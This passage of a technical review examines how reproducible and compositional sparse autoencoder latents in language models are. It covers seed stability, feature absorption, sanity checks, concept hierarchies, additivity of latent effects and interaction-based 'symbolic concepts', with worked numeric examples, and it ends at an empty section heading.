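Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across autoencoders trained with different seeds. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. A latent with a match in 57 of the 95 would have a reappearance rate of 0.6.

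The average rate was about 75%. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model was different, and the criterion did not take the encoder into account. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on up to ten billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

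Removing stable latents also did far more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its real activations. The researchers removed randomly chosen stable latents from one reconstruction and four times as many unstable latents from another, to compensate for unstable latents being active less often.

Stable and unstable latents tended to respond to different things. One unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor", while one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Automatically written descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

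A second training run may not recover a latent even when it recovers the structure that the latent describes. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so none of them match, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

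Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where unstable latents from different seeds spanned nearly the same region of activation space. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one spanned by stable latents. They reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 80 ordinary concepts and 20 whose directions lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the ordinary concepts almost every time, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

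In such cases the model determines the region, and the seed determines which directions the autoencoder uses to describe it. A concept manifold can produce the same ambiguity, since many sets of directions can describe one curve. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

The rule for choosing active latents may also account for some of the disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied maps of how latents at one layer affect latents at the next. Much of a map is lost when it is carried over to a dictionary trained from another seed, and the lost part involves latents that fall just below the TopK cutoff. A dictionary may therefore contain a suitable latent that the cutoff switches off.

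### Changing the size of the dictionary

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) made this idea testable by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

One test of completeness is to add latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Suppose that an activation is (3, 2) and the smaller dictionary rebuilds it as (3, 0), a squared error of 4. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 2) removes the error, so that latent supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding a latent that contributes another (3, 0) gives (6, 0) and raises the error to 13, because the same information is counted twice.

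Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 Small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction. One of them responded to "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one.

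Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one at once, which suggested that they were combinations rather than items the smaller dictionary had missed. Enlarging a dictionary might therefore not make it complete. To break the combinations into parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and described each direction as a sum of about four of them.

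A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts also resembled latents from a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Two different procedures therefore found similar items, which is some evidence that the items are not specific to either procedure.

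The case that smaller dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the case that the latents of large ones are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. GPT-2 might also use "Einstein" as a single unit, even though the latent's direction is close to a sum of others. The meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder with its own seed and size, so the parts it finds may not be atomic either.

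### How sparsity leaves gaps in general items

When researchers train a larger dictionary, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. This feature splitting makes the vocabulary depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose, but the narrower latents can still be accurate.

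Feature absorption is more misleading. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S, which may be inactive on "short" because a separate latent for "short" has taken over its role. The first latent then stands for "starts with S, except for *short*", an exception that has no basis in spelling.

Sparsity rewards this arrangement. In a simplified example, let the first coordinate of an activation represent starting with S and the second represent everything else about the word "short". The activation for "short" is (3, 4). An autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

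| | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate** | Direction (1, 0), strength 3 | Direction (0, 1), strength 4 | 7 |
| **Absorbed** | Inactive | Direction (0.6, 0.8), strength 5 | 5 |

Both reconstructions are exact, but absorption has lower total strength and uses one latent instead of two. A penalty on strength and a limit on the number of active latents therefore both favour it. The activation for "short" still contains the component for S, so the gap comes from the extraction method, not from the model.

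Chanin and colleagues, whom Jin and colleagues cite, found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders. Absorption is easy to overlook because anyone who reads the texts on which the S latent is most active will see it active only on words that start with S.

Absorption also limits what we can learn from comparing seeds. Every run uses the same sparsity rule, so the same distorted latent could reappear each time. An item's stability across seeds is evidence that it is not an accident of one run, but does not rule out a bias shared by all the runs. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason seeds disagree, because absorption and disagreement respond differently to changes in the training settings.

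### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary's good scores on standard tests may not depend on what it has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by preventing parts of an autoencoder from learning. They used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder directions at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions change but kept each one's similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The rest of each autoencoder trained normally.

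One of their tests was causal editing. They replaced some of the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changed and how often the others stayed the same. The table gives these scores for one type of autoencoder and the share of variance explained for another:

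| Version | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also scored nearly as well as full training on automated interpretation (0.88 against 0.90). In a further test, the researchers chose the single latent that best identified a property, such as the topic of a news story, and trained a classifier on it. The classifiers were right 70% of the time with either full training or a frozen decoder, and 65% with a frozen encoder.

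The near-ties with the soft-frozen version are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen directions still had plenty of room to learn. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing, which suggests that learned directions matter for both.

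The classifier result is harder to dismiss. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will probably correlate with a given topic by chance, so finding a latent that matches a concept is poor evidence that the autoencoder isolated that concept.

All these autoencoders used activations from a trained model, and those activations contain information about topics and places no matter how the dictionary describes the activations. The experiment therefore tests whether the scores can detect good dictionaries, not whether the model has concepts. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

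### Networks that have learned nothing

Testing an extraction method on a network with random weights shows what the method produces when there are no learned concepts to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to such networks. The autoencoders' latents still received plausible descriptions, and the descriptions' scores did not separate random transformers from trained ones.

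One reason may be that even an untrained transformer gives each token its own vector. A latent can therefore respond reliably to one word or word fragment, and a description such as "the word *lock*" would be accurate. Such a latent reflects a regularity in the input text and nothing that the network learned, so an accurate description alone does not show that an item belongs to a model's vocabulary.

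Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a trained and a random copy of GPT-2, using the same design and autoencoder settings for both. The descriptions again scored well in the random copy. But the share of stable latents, those that reappear across seeds, was far lower there than in the trained copy, where a large group was stable. This held over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Stability thus distinguished the two copies when description scores did not. The result supports the view that training creates some of the structure autoencoders find, although it does not establish that each stable latent is a unit the model uses.

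### Whether latents form hierarchies

If splitting produces separate latents for algebra and geometry, a researcher might group both under mathematics. Such a hierarchy would make dictionary size matter less, because broad and narrow items could coexist as levels of one vocabulary. But it would have to reflect relations between the concepts, not just patterns in when the latents are active.

Earlier methods treat one latent as the parent of another if it is active almost whenever the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this produces false parents. One latent with no clear meaning was active on about 20% of tokens, so it qualified as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another responded mainly to time expressions such as "today" and "morning" but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it qualified as the parent of a latent for those two words.

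Cao and colleagues add a second condition, that the parent's direction must help to represent the child's concept. They train a probe to detect when the child is active and use the probe's direction, d*, as an estimate of that concept. The score for a pair is

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the latents' decoder directions. If the first product is 0.8 and the second is 0.1, the score is 0.1, so a good child cannot make up for an unrelated parent. The time latent scored well with two latents for more specific expressions of time and badly with the political one.

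Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out a longer list of requirements in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* Children should be more specific than their parent and similar to one another. A parent such as "tennis" should be active whenever its child "tennis racket" is, and usually at least as strongly. The parent's activation should also get stronger as its children's activations do.

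Grandien and colleagues applied these requirements to several kinds of autoencoder trained on images. The latents generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption systematically damaged those hierarchies. In the familiar form of absorption, the parent is inactive when the child is active. They also describe a soft form, in which the parent becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger. Both forms could arise in language models, because sparsity creates the same incentive there, but results from images cannot show how common they are in those models.

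### Training for consistency

Gerasimov and colleagues recommend measuring stability alongside the quality of descriptions. Researchers could then set aside latents that appear in only one run, though this requires training several autoencoders. Researchers could also train for stability, but this often makes the reconstruction worse. On GPT-2, 81% of the latents in autoencoders with the older strength penalty were stable, and almost none were unstable. But these autoencoders explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders with about as many active latents.

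Combining runs seems to avoid this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. During the brief training, some latents moved towards less stable directions, so those directions probably help with reconstruction.

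Other methods address absorption rather than disagreement between seeds. Cao and colleagues' *Tree SAE* assigns each latent a parent and allows it to be active only when its parent is. The broad latents must also reconstruct the activation as well as they can before the narrower ones add detail, which encourages parents and children to represent related concepts. Cao and colleagues report that *Tree SAE* finds more coherent parent-child pairs than earlier designs and handles absorption at least as well. But the design guarantees that an active child has an active parent, so that pattern is not evidence about the language model.

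Jin and colleagues change the penalty so that it takes account of many texts at once. For each latent, they square its strengths across a batch of texts, add them up and take the square root, then add the results for pairs of latents. Consider a batch that contains "short" and four other words that start with S, each with activation (3, 0) in the earlier example:

| Penalty | Separate latents | Absorbed |
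|---|---|---|
| Total strength | 15 + 4 = 19 | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| Square root across the batch | √45 + √16 ≈ 10.7 | √36 + √25 = 11 |

Unlike the ordinary penalty, which favours absorption, the new one favours keeping the latents separate. To avoid merging unrelated concepts, the method weights the penalty by how similar the two latents' directions are. The mathematical guarantee requires the general concept to be much more prominent than whatever is specific to the narrow one. This condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 cases of absorption that Jin and colleagues examined.

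They call their method *consistency regularisation*, meaning that a single latent should represent a concept across different texts. A dictionary could be consistent in that sense and still change with the random seed.

### When there is a unique dictionary to find

Better training can recover a unique dictionary only if the activations determine one. Compressed sensing can identify which known directions make up a sum, but an autoencoder also has to learn the directions.

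Mathematicians have proved that simple autoencoders can recover a hidden dictionary under certain conditions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) summarizes the proofs as typically assuming that items occur independently and that their directions are not too similar. The first assumption is false for text, since a mention of Wimbledon makes a mention of tennis more likely. The second is also doubtful, because related concepts may overlap in ways useful to the model. According to recent analyses, recovery can also fail when too many items are active at once, when more than one dictionary fits the data, or when training settles on a poor solution.

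Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on artificial activations, where they knew the right answer. They placed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, chosen independently. They also gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active items.

When all the items were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. These three therefore missed a dictionary that was in the data, and a fairly good reconstruction was not enough to tell whether a method had found it.

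Real concepts vary greatly in how often they occur. When the artificial items also varied in frequency, TopK recovered 43% of them, while the other designs recovered 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. One of those other designs, JumpReLU, was more stable than TopK in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2. The comparison is indirect because the data were different, but it is a reason not to assume that the most stable method is also the most accurate.

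### Doing without canonical units

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest that researchers either look for them with other methods or choose the dictionary size that best suits their task. Paulo and Belrose similarly call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. They think the space can be usefully divided into categories in many ways, and that those categories can be divided further.

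The items are not arbitrary on this view, because a latent for European cities and separate latents for Paris and Rome can all predict what a model will do. Similarly, a country's population can be divided accurately by age or by occupation. Someone who wants to change a model's answer about Paris needs a latent that has the right effect, and it doesn't matter much whether another autoencoder would have produced the same one.

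Completeness matters more for safety. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features would let researchers verify that it will never lie. Finding no latent for deception in one dictionary would be weak evidence for that, since a larger dictionary, or one trained with another seed, might contain one. A partial vocabulary can help show that a model represents something, but it is much less informative about what the model does not represent.

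## Whether discovered items combine predictably

An item could be stable and belong to the model without combining with other items in any regular way. Researchers have looked for three kinds of regularity, and a model can have one without the others. First, the vector for small white birds might be the sum of the vectors for small birds and white birds. Second, removing two items together might change the model's output by the sum of the changes from removing each one separately. Third, a model, or a method for reading its activations, might handle a combination of familiar concepts that was absent from its training data.

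### Adding concept vectors

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, tested whether concepts can be combined by adding their directions in CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors. Principal component analysis of CLIP's vectors for bird photographs produced one direction that picked out white birds and another that picked out small birds. But the photographs that best matched the sum of these directions did not show small white birds.

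CLIP itself was not the main problem. Stein and colleagues averaged its vectors over labelled examples of each concept, such as all the images of red objects. They then trained a linear model to detect combinations, such as red spheres, from how closely an image matched each average. They repeated the test with directions from unsupervised methods, and with Llama 2's vectors for true and false statements on three topics. The scores are average precision, where 1 is perfect:

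| Source of the directions | Simple objects | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| K-means clustering | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Compositional Concept Extraction | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |

Averages of labelled examples predicted combinations much better than any unsupervised method for bird images. Even these averages did poorly for statements, so the image results may not carry over to language models.

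A direction can correctly identify its own concept and still give the wrong result when added to another direction. Suppose a model represents a red sphere as (1, 1), a red cube as (1, −1), a blue sphere as (−1, 1) and a blue cube as (−1, −1). The direction (3, −2) separates the colours, because its dot product is positive with both red objects and negative with both blue ones. The direction (0, 1) separates spheres from cubes in the same way. Their sum, (3, −1), should match the red sphere best, but its dot product is 2 with the red sphere and 4 with the red cube. This happens because the direction for red also favours cubes, and adding the direction for spheres doesn't fully offset that.

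The labelled averages mostly avoided this. For the simple objects, directions for colours were nearly at right angles to directions for shapes (the cosine similarity of red and sphere was −0.03). Two colour directions were much further from a right angle (−0.49 for red and green), but there is no need to add them because an object can't be both colours all over.

Compositional Concept Extraction, the remedy Stein and colleagues propose, builds in this pattern by looking for a whole attribute at once. The algorithm finds a small subspace in which the vectors form well-separated clusters, and treats each cluster as one value of an attribute, such as one colour. It then removes that subspace from every vector and searches what is left for another attribute, so directions for different attributes are always at right angles.

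The method had the lowest error of the unsupervised methods on a measure like Andreas's tree reconstruction error, but the table shows that it had no advantage in detecting combinations of birds' attributes or of topic and truth. It did find a concept that the bird dataset doesn't label, birds in people's hands, and adding the direction for white birds to the direction for this concept gave white birds in hands. A person still had to choose the number of attributes and name each concept from its best-matching images. Some combinations should not be sums, and Stein and colleagues give the example of "hot dog", whose meaning is not "hot" plus "dog".

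### Why an autoencoder learns combinations

The sparsity penalty that causes absorption in sparse autoencoders also favours a single latent for a combination, which is another reason the items they return may not combine predictably. For example, if blue is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), reconstructing a blue square takes a total strength of 2 with separate latents, but only 1.41 with one latent whose direction is (0.71, 0.71).

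The saving occurs only when a blue square does, so a latent for a combination lowers the average loss more if the combination is frequent. Suppose that the penalty is half the total strength, that blue squares make up 5% of the data, and that the autoencoder has one spare latent. Ignoring shrinkage, using it for blue squares lowers the average loss by 0.5 × 0.59 × 5%, or about 0.015. Using it instead for a new concept that has a strength of 1 in 1% of the data would replace a squared error of 1 with a penalty of 0.5, lowering the average loss by 0.5 × 1%, or 0.005. Training therefore favours a latent for a combination the dictionary could already express over one for a concept it can't express. Leask and colleagues' Einstein latent may be a combination of this kind.

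### What an adjective does to a noun's latents

A yellow shovel is still fully a shovel. If latents worked like a list of properties, adding "yellow" would activate some new latents and leave those for "shovel" active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, mainly in a small Gemma 3 model. They put each noun into a sentence of the form "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. They then calculated

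lost share = (latents active without adjectives but inactive with them) / (latents active without adjectives)

If "shovel" activates 50 latents and only 35 of them remain active in "yellow shovel", the lost share is 15/50, or 30%. The measured share was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives, and often in later layers too. Models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar trends.

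The latents that autoencoders learn can combine predictably. Bolik and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 70 known concepts. When the autoencoders were wide enough, the latents active for two concepts together were close to the combined set of latents active for each concept alone. TopK autoencoders are an exception because one latent must switch off whenever another switches on.

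Combined latents and absorption probably account for some of the losses, but Bolik and colleagues doubt they account for most. Autoencoders designed to reduce absorption showed broadly the same trends. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the model may already have used the information they carried. At the noun, about 80% of these had an input close to zero instead of a strongly negative one, which means their signal had faded rather than been actively suppressed.

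The test is also stricter than it looks, because it counts a latent as lost even if it was barely active before it switched off. A latent that drops from a strength of 10 to 5 counts as kept. Some losses may be correct. For example, a latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them, which has nothing to do with the concept of a shovel. The results are good evidence against treating the set of active latents as a list of the object's properties, but weaker evidence that the model's representation of shovels has changed.

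### Whether effects on behaviour add up

The latents' effects on the model's output might add together even when the set of active latents is unstable. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this by removing latents in many combinations. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and chose a random subset to keep. They subtracted the contributions of the rest of the 16 from the activation, left everything else unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They recorded a single number, such as how much higher the model scored "are" than "is".

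With 16 latents there are 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them for each prompt, fitted a model to 256 and tested its predictions on the other 128. A first-order model gives each latent one fixed effect and adds up the effects of the latents that remain. A pairwise model also has a term for every pair. The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variation that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained:

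SARᵣ = (mean squared error of the best model of order r) / (variance of the output across subsets)

The pairwise terms come from an alternating sum. For latents a and b, it is

interaction = g(both) − g(a only) − g(b only) + g(neither)

where g is the output when the model keeps the latents named. Suppose that the outputs are 0 for neither, 2 for a, 3 for b and 9 for both. The interaction is 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4, because the two latents together raise the output by 4 more than the sum of their separate effects.

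| Latents kept | Output | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 |
| a | 2 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 9 | 8 |

The best additive prediction is off by 1 in every case, so its mean squared error is 1. The outputs have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 11.25, so SAR₁ is 1/11.25, or about 9%. The calculation is the same as for the second set of coloured shapes, but applied to the model's behaviour instead of its vectors.

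When there are more latents, the interaction between a and b may depend on which others are present, so the calculation averages it over them. Ma and colleagues prove that if each latent has an independent 50% chance of staying, SAR₁ can be calculated from the squares of these average interactions. Each square is divided by 16 for a pair, 64 for a group of three, and so on, and the sum of the results is divided by the variance. In the example, the squared error is 4²/16 = 1.

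An autoencoder's decoder always adds its latents, but the layers that follow are not linear, so the residual may not be low. Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. Across these 18 settings, the median residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, so the latents' separate effects explained more than 90% of the variation on a typical prompt. Adding terms for pairs of latents improved the predictions in every setting, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996.

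Part of this additivity might come from the model's later layers rather than the latents. To check, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same subspace and have the same total. The latents had a lower median residual in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the mixtures. But the gap was sometimes tiny. When Mistral compared numbers, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656. This is evidence that the latents are better units than arbitrary directions in the same space, but another dictionary might do just as well.

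The residual was usually lower in later layers, but so was the residual for the random mixtures, so part of the trend reflects how little computation remains after those layers. Across six autoencoders for one layer of a smaller Gemma model, reconstruction error had almost no relation to how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction for an effect.

Effects were much less additive when the researchers added latents than when they removed already active ones. They took 16 published latents for steering Llama, spread over 16 layers, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The first-order model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and its rank correlation with the actual results was 0.5874. Adding pairwise terms reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.7790. Within individual subjects,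 however, pairwise terms lowered the correlation in 4 of 14, with the largest drop in law, from 0.51 to 0.42.

These results suggest that studying active latents one at a time is often enough to learn what they do together, but that it isn't safe to add several at once to change a model's behaviour. The researchers also fitted each latent's effect separately for every prompt, so a latent could have a perfectly additive effect in two prompts while pushing the answer in opposite directions. The low residuals therefore don't show systematicity, which requires a part to contribute roughly the same thing in different wholes.

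### Groups of latents for countries and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested the same items in different combinations, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Their items were groups of latents that spanned several layers. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt, and discarded latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The latents that remained connected formed the groups, and usually only two or three groups had much effect on the answer.

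From prompts about capitals, currencies and languages, they obtained a group for each of ten countries and one for each relation. The groups for China from questions about its capital and its currency were identical. When the model was answering a question about China's capital, the researchers could set the groups for "China" and "capital" to zero and amplify those for "Nigeria" and "language". The model then answered "English". They made similar edits for translating words and for transforming verbs, with these average success rates:

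| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two edits succeeded independently, both would work in about 0.96 × 0.93 = 89% of cases for countries, close to the actual 90%. For translation the same calculation gives 74%, so the edits interfered with each other to some extent. The verb figure combines very different results. Combined edits worked 79% of the time when the new task was to give a verb's first letter, but at most 2% of the time when it was to give a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. In one failure, edits meant to switch the model from finding an antonym of "break" to capitalising "include" made it output "Exclude", because the antonym relation survived the edit and applied to the new word.

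When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential latent for each country and relation, instead of the whole group, the success rate for combined edits fell from 90% to 75%. A concept may therefore combine well as a group of latents even if no single latent in the group does.

The success with countries resembles McCoy and colleagues' edits to fillers and roles, but here nobody had to supply a role for every token. Deng and colleagues still chose among the groups by hand after seeing how each affected the answers, and for translation and verbs they merged several groups to represent one concept. They also found the automatic descriptions of the latents unreliable, and none of the groups for Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

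### Interactions between input words

The alternating sum can also be applied to a network's inputs, with no need to extract directions from its activations. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses it to define "symbolic concepts". *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word means this alone, so a network that has learned the phrase's meaning should respond to the two together.

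To measure such a response, the researchers mask some of the words and record the network's score for its answer. For a set of words S, the interaction is

I(S) = Σ_T⊆S (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

Here T runs over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself. |S| is the number of words in S, and v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible. For two words, this is the alternating sum from before. If the score is 0 with everything masked, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible and 2.3 with both visible, the interaction is 2.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 2. It is an AND interaction because masking either word removes it.

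An OR interaction has its effect when at least one of its words is visible. Suppose a film review's score is 0 when neither "great" nor "superb" is visible, and 1 when either or both are. Describing this fully takes three AND interactions (1 for each word and −1 for the pair) but only one OR interaction. With ten interchangeable words, a single OR interaction replaces 1,023 AND interactions.

Adding up the AND interactions among the visible words always gives the network's score exactly. This holds for any function, even one that gives random scores, so it can't be evidence of symbols. The group's substantive claim is that nearly all interactions in trained networks are close to zero. Li and Zhang tested networks for tabular data, images and three-dimensional shapes, and counted an interaction as important if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest. They found about 20–80 important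 interactions per input.

Li and Zhang raise the main objection, that the interactions may be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. They reply that if so, there would be no reason for the same interactions to recur. They found that important interactions often did recur across inputs of the same category, and usually pushed the score in the same direction. For example, the combination of a light, a front wheel and a middle frame raised the score for "motorbike" on all five shapes they show. The reply is reasonable, but people had already divided the shapes into 8–10 named parts, which allows at most 1,024 interactions. Finding a few dozen important ones is therefore less striking than it would be for a long text. Li and Zhang also allow OR interactions partly to shorten the list, so some of the sparsity comes from the method.

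Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has relatively few important interactions if it meets three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than some maximum number of inputs, which is smaller than the total.
- The network's average score rises as fewer inputs are masked.
- The network's confidence does not fall sharply when some inputs are masked.

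None of the conditions concerns the network's design, so Ren and colleagues conclude that sparse interactions come from the task, in particular from the need to handle partly hidden inputs. They support the limit on size with measurements from three language models, including LLaMA 7B, in which interactions among many words were usually close to zero.

However, much of the result follows from the limit on size alone. Twenty words have more than a million possible interactions, but only 1,350 of them involve three words or fewer. A limit of three would therefore rule out 99.9% before the other conditions applied. Some language also seems to need large interactions. For example, whether a sentence with several negations is positive or negative depends on all of them together. Ren and colleagues accept that such exceptions exist, but argue that interactions are still sparse overall. The results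 also depend on what replaces a masked input, such as an average value or a blank.

Even if the interactions are sparse, calling them symbols is questionable. An interaction is a set of particular inputs, so "green hand" and "novice" are different interactions even if the network treats them alike. The method also describes how the output depends on the input, without identifying a unit inside the network that could appear in new combinations. Ren and colleagues set aside the cognitive question of what a concept is. There is better support for their narrower claim that a short list of word combinations can reproduce a network's scores.

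### Combinations missing from the training data

None of these experiments shows what happens with new combinations. For example, Gemma answered all of Deng and colleagues' questions correctly before any editing, so it already knew every pair of country and relation. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied new combinations using artificial activations whose true concepts and directions they knew. They trained methods on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. For instance, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3.

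The task was to tell whether concept 1 had a strength above 0.5. In the training data, concept 2 was always present when concept 1 was, so a method could do well by relying partly on concept 2. This shortcut fails when concept 1 appears with concept 3.

Superposition makes the problem harder. In the first section's example, three colours share two dimensions: red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Consider three mixtures and whether red is above 0.5 in each:

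| Mixture | Activation | Is red above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 red and 1 green | (0.1, 0.87) | Yes |
| 0.6 red and 1 blue | (0.1, −0.87) | Yes |
| 0.1 red | (0.1, 0) | No |

The third activation lies halfway between the other two. Any linear probe that classifies both of those as positive must also classify the point between them as positive, so no linear probe can get all three right, even though every activation is a sum of colour vectors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe such concepts as linearly represented but not linearly accessible. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions, and they estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one.

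A sparse search can solve the colour problem. Given the three colour vectors, the only way to make (0.1, 0) from at most two of them, with positive strengths, is to use 0.1 of red. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a search algorithm called FISTA, which works out the strengths afresh for each activation. A sparse autoencoder's encoder instead calculates them in one step, using weights learned from the training data.

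When the researchers gave FISTA the true directions, it was right about 97% of the time on the withheld combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, so the new combinations were solvable in principle. When FISTA used directions learned from the data by a classical method, it did better than a linear probe when there were up to 500 concepts (0.92 against 0.83), but did worse when there were more. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size, and more training data did not fix this.

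The autoencoders' encoders seemed a likely cause of the failure, since they had learned from the training combinations. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an autoencoder's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA, a better search method, the results barely improved because the directions themselves were wrong. Some autoencoders may not have this problem, since a TopK autoencoder succeeded on Korznikov and colleagues' easiest artificial data. However, concepts occurred independently in that data, so the harder test is probably more realistic.

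On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, classifiers that used FISTA with learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for those that used a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for those that used the raw activations. These tests did not withhold any combinations, so they show that FISTA is practical for a language model but not that it handles new combinations better.

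### Why compositional vectors do not guarantee generalisation

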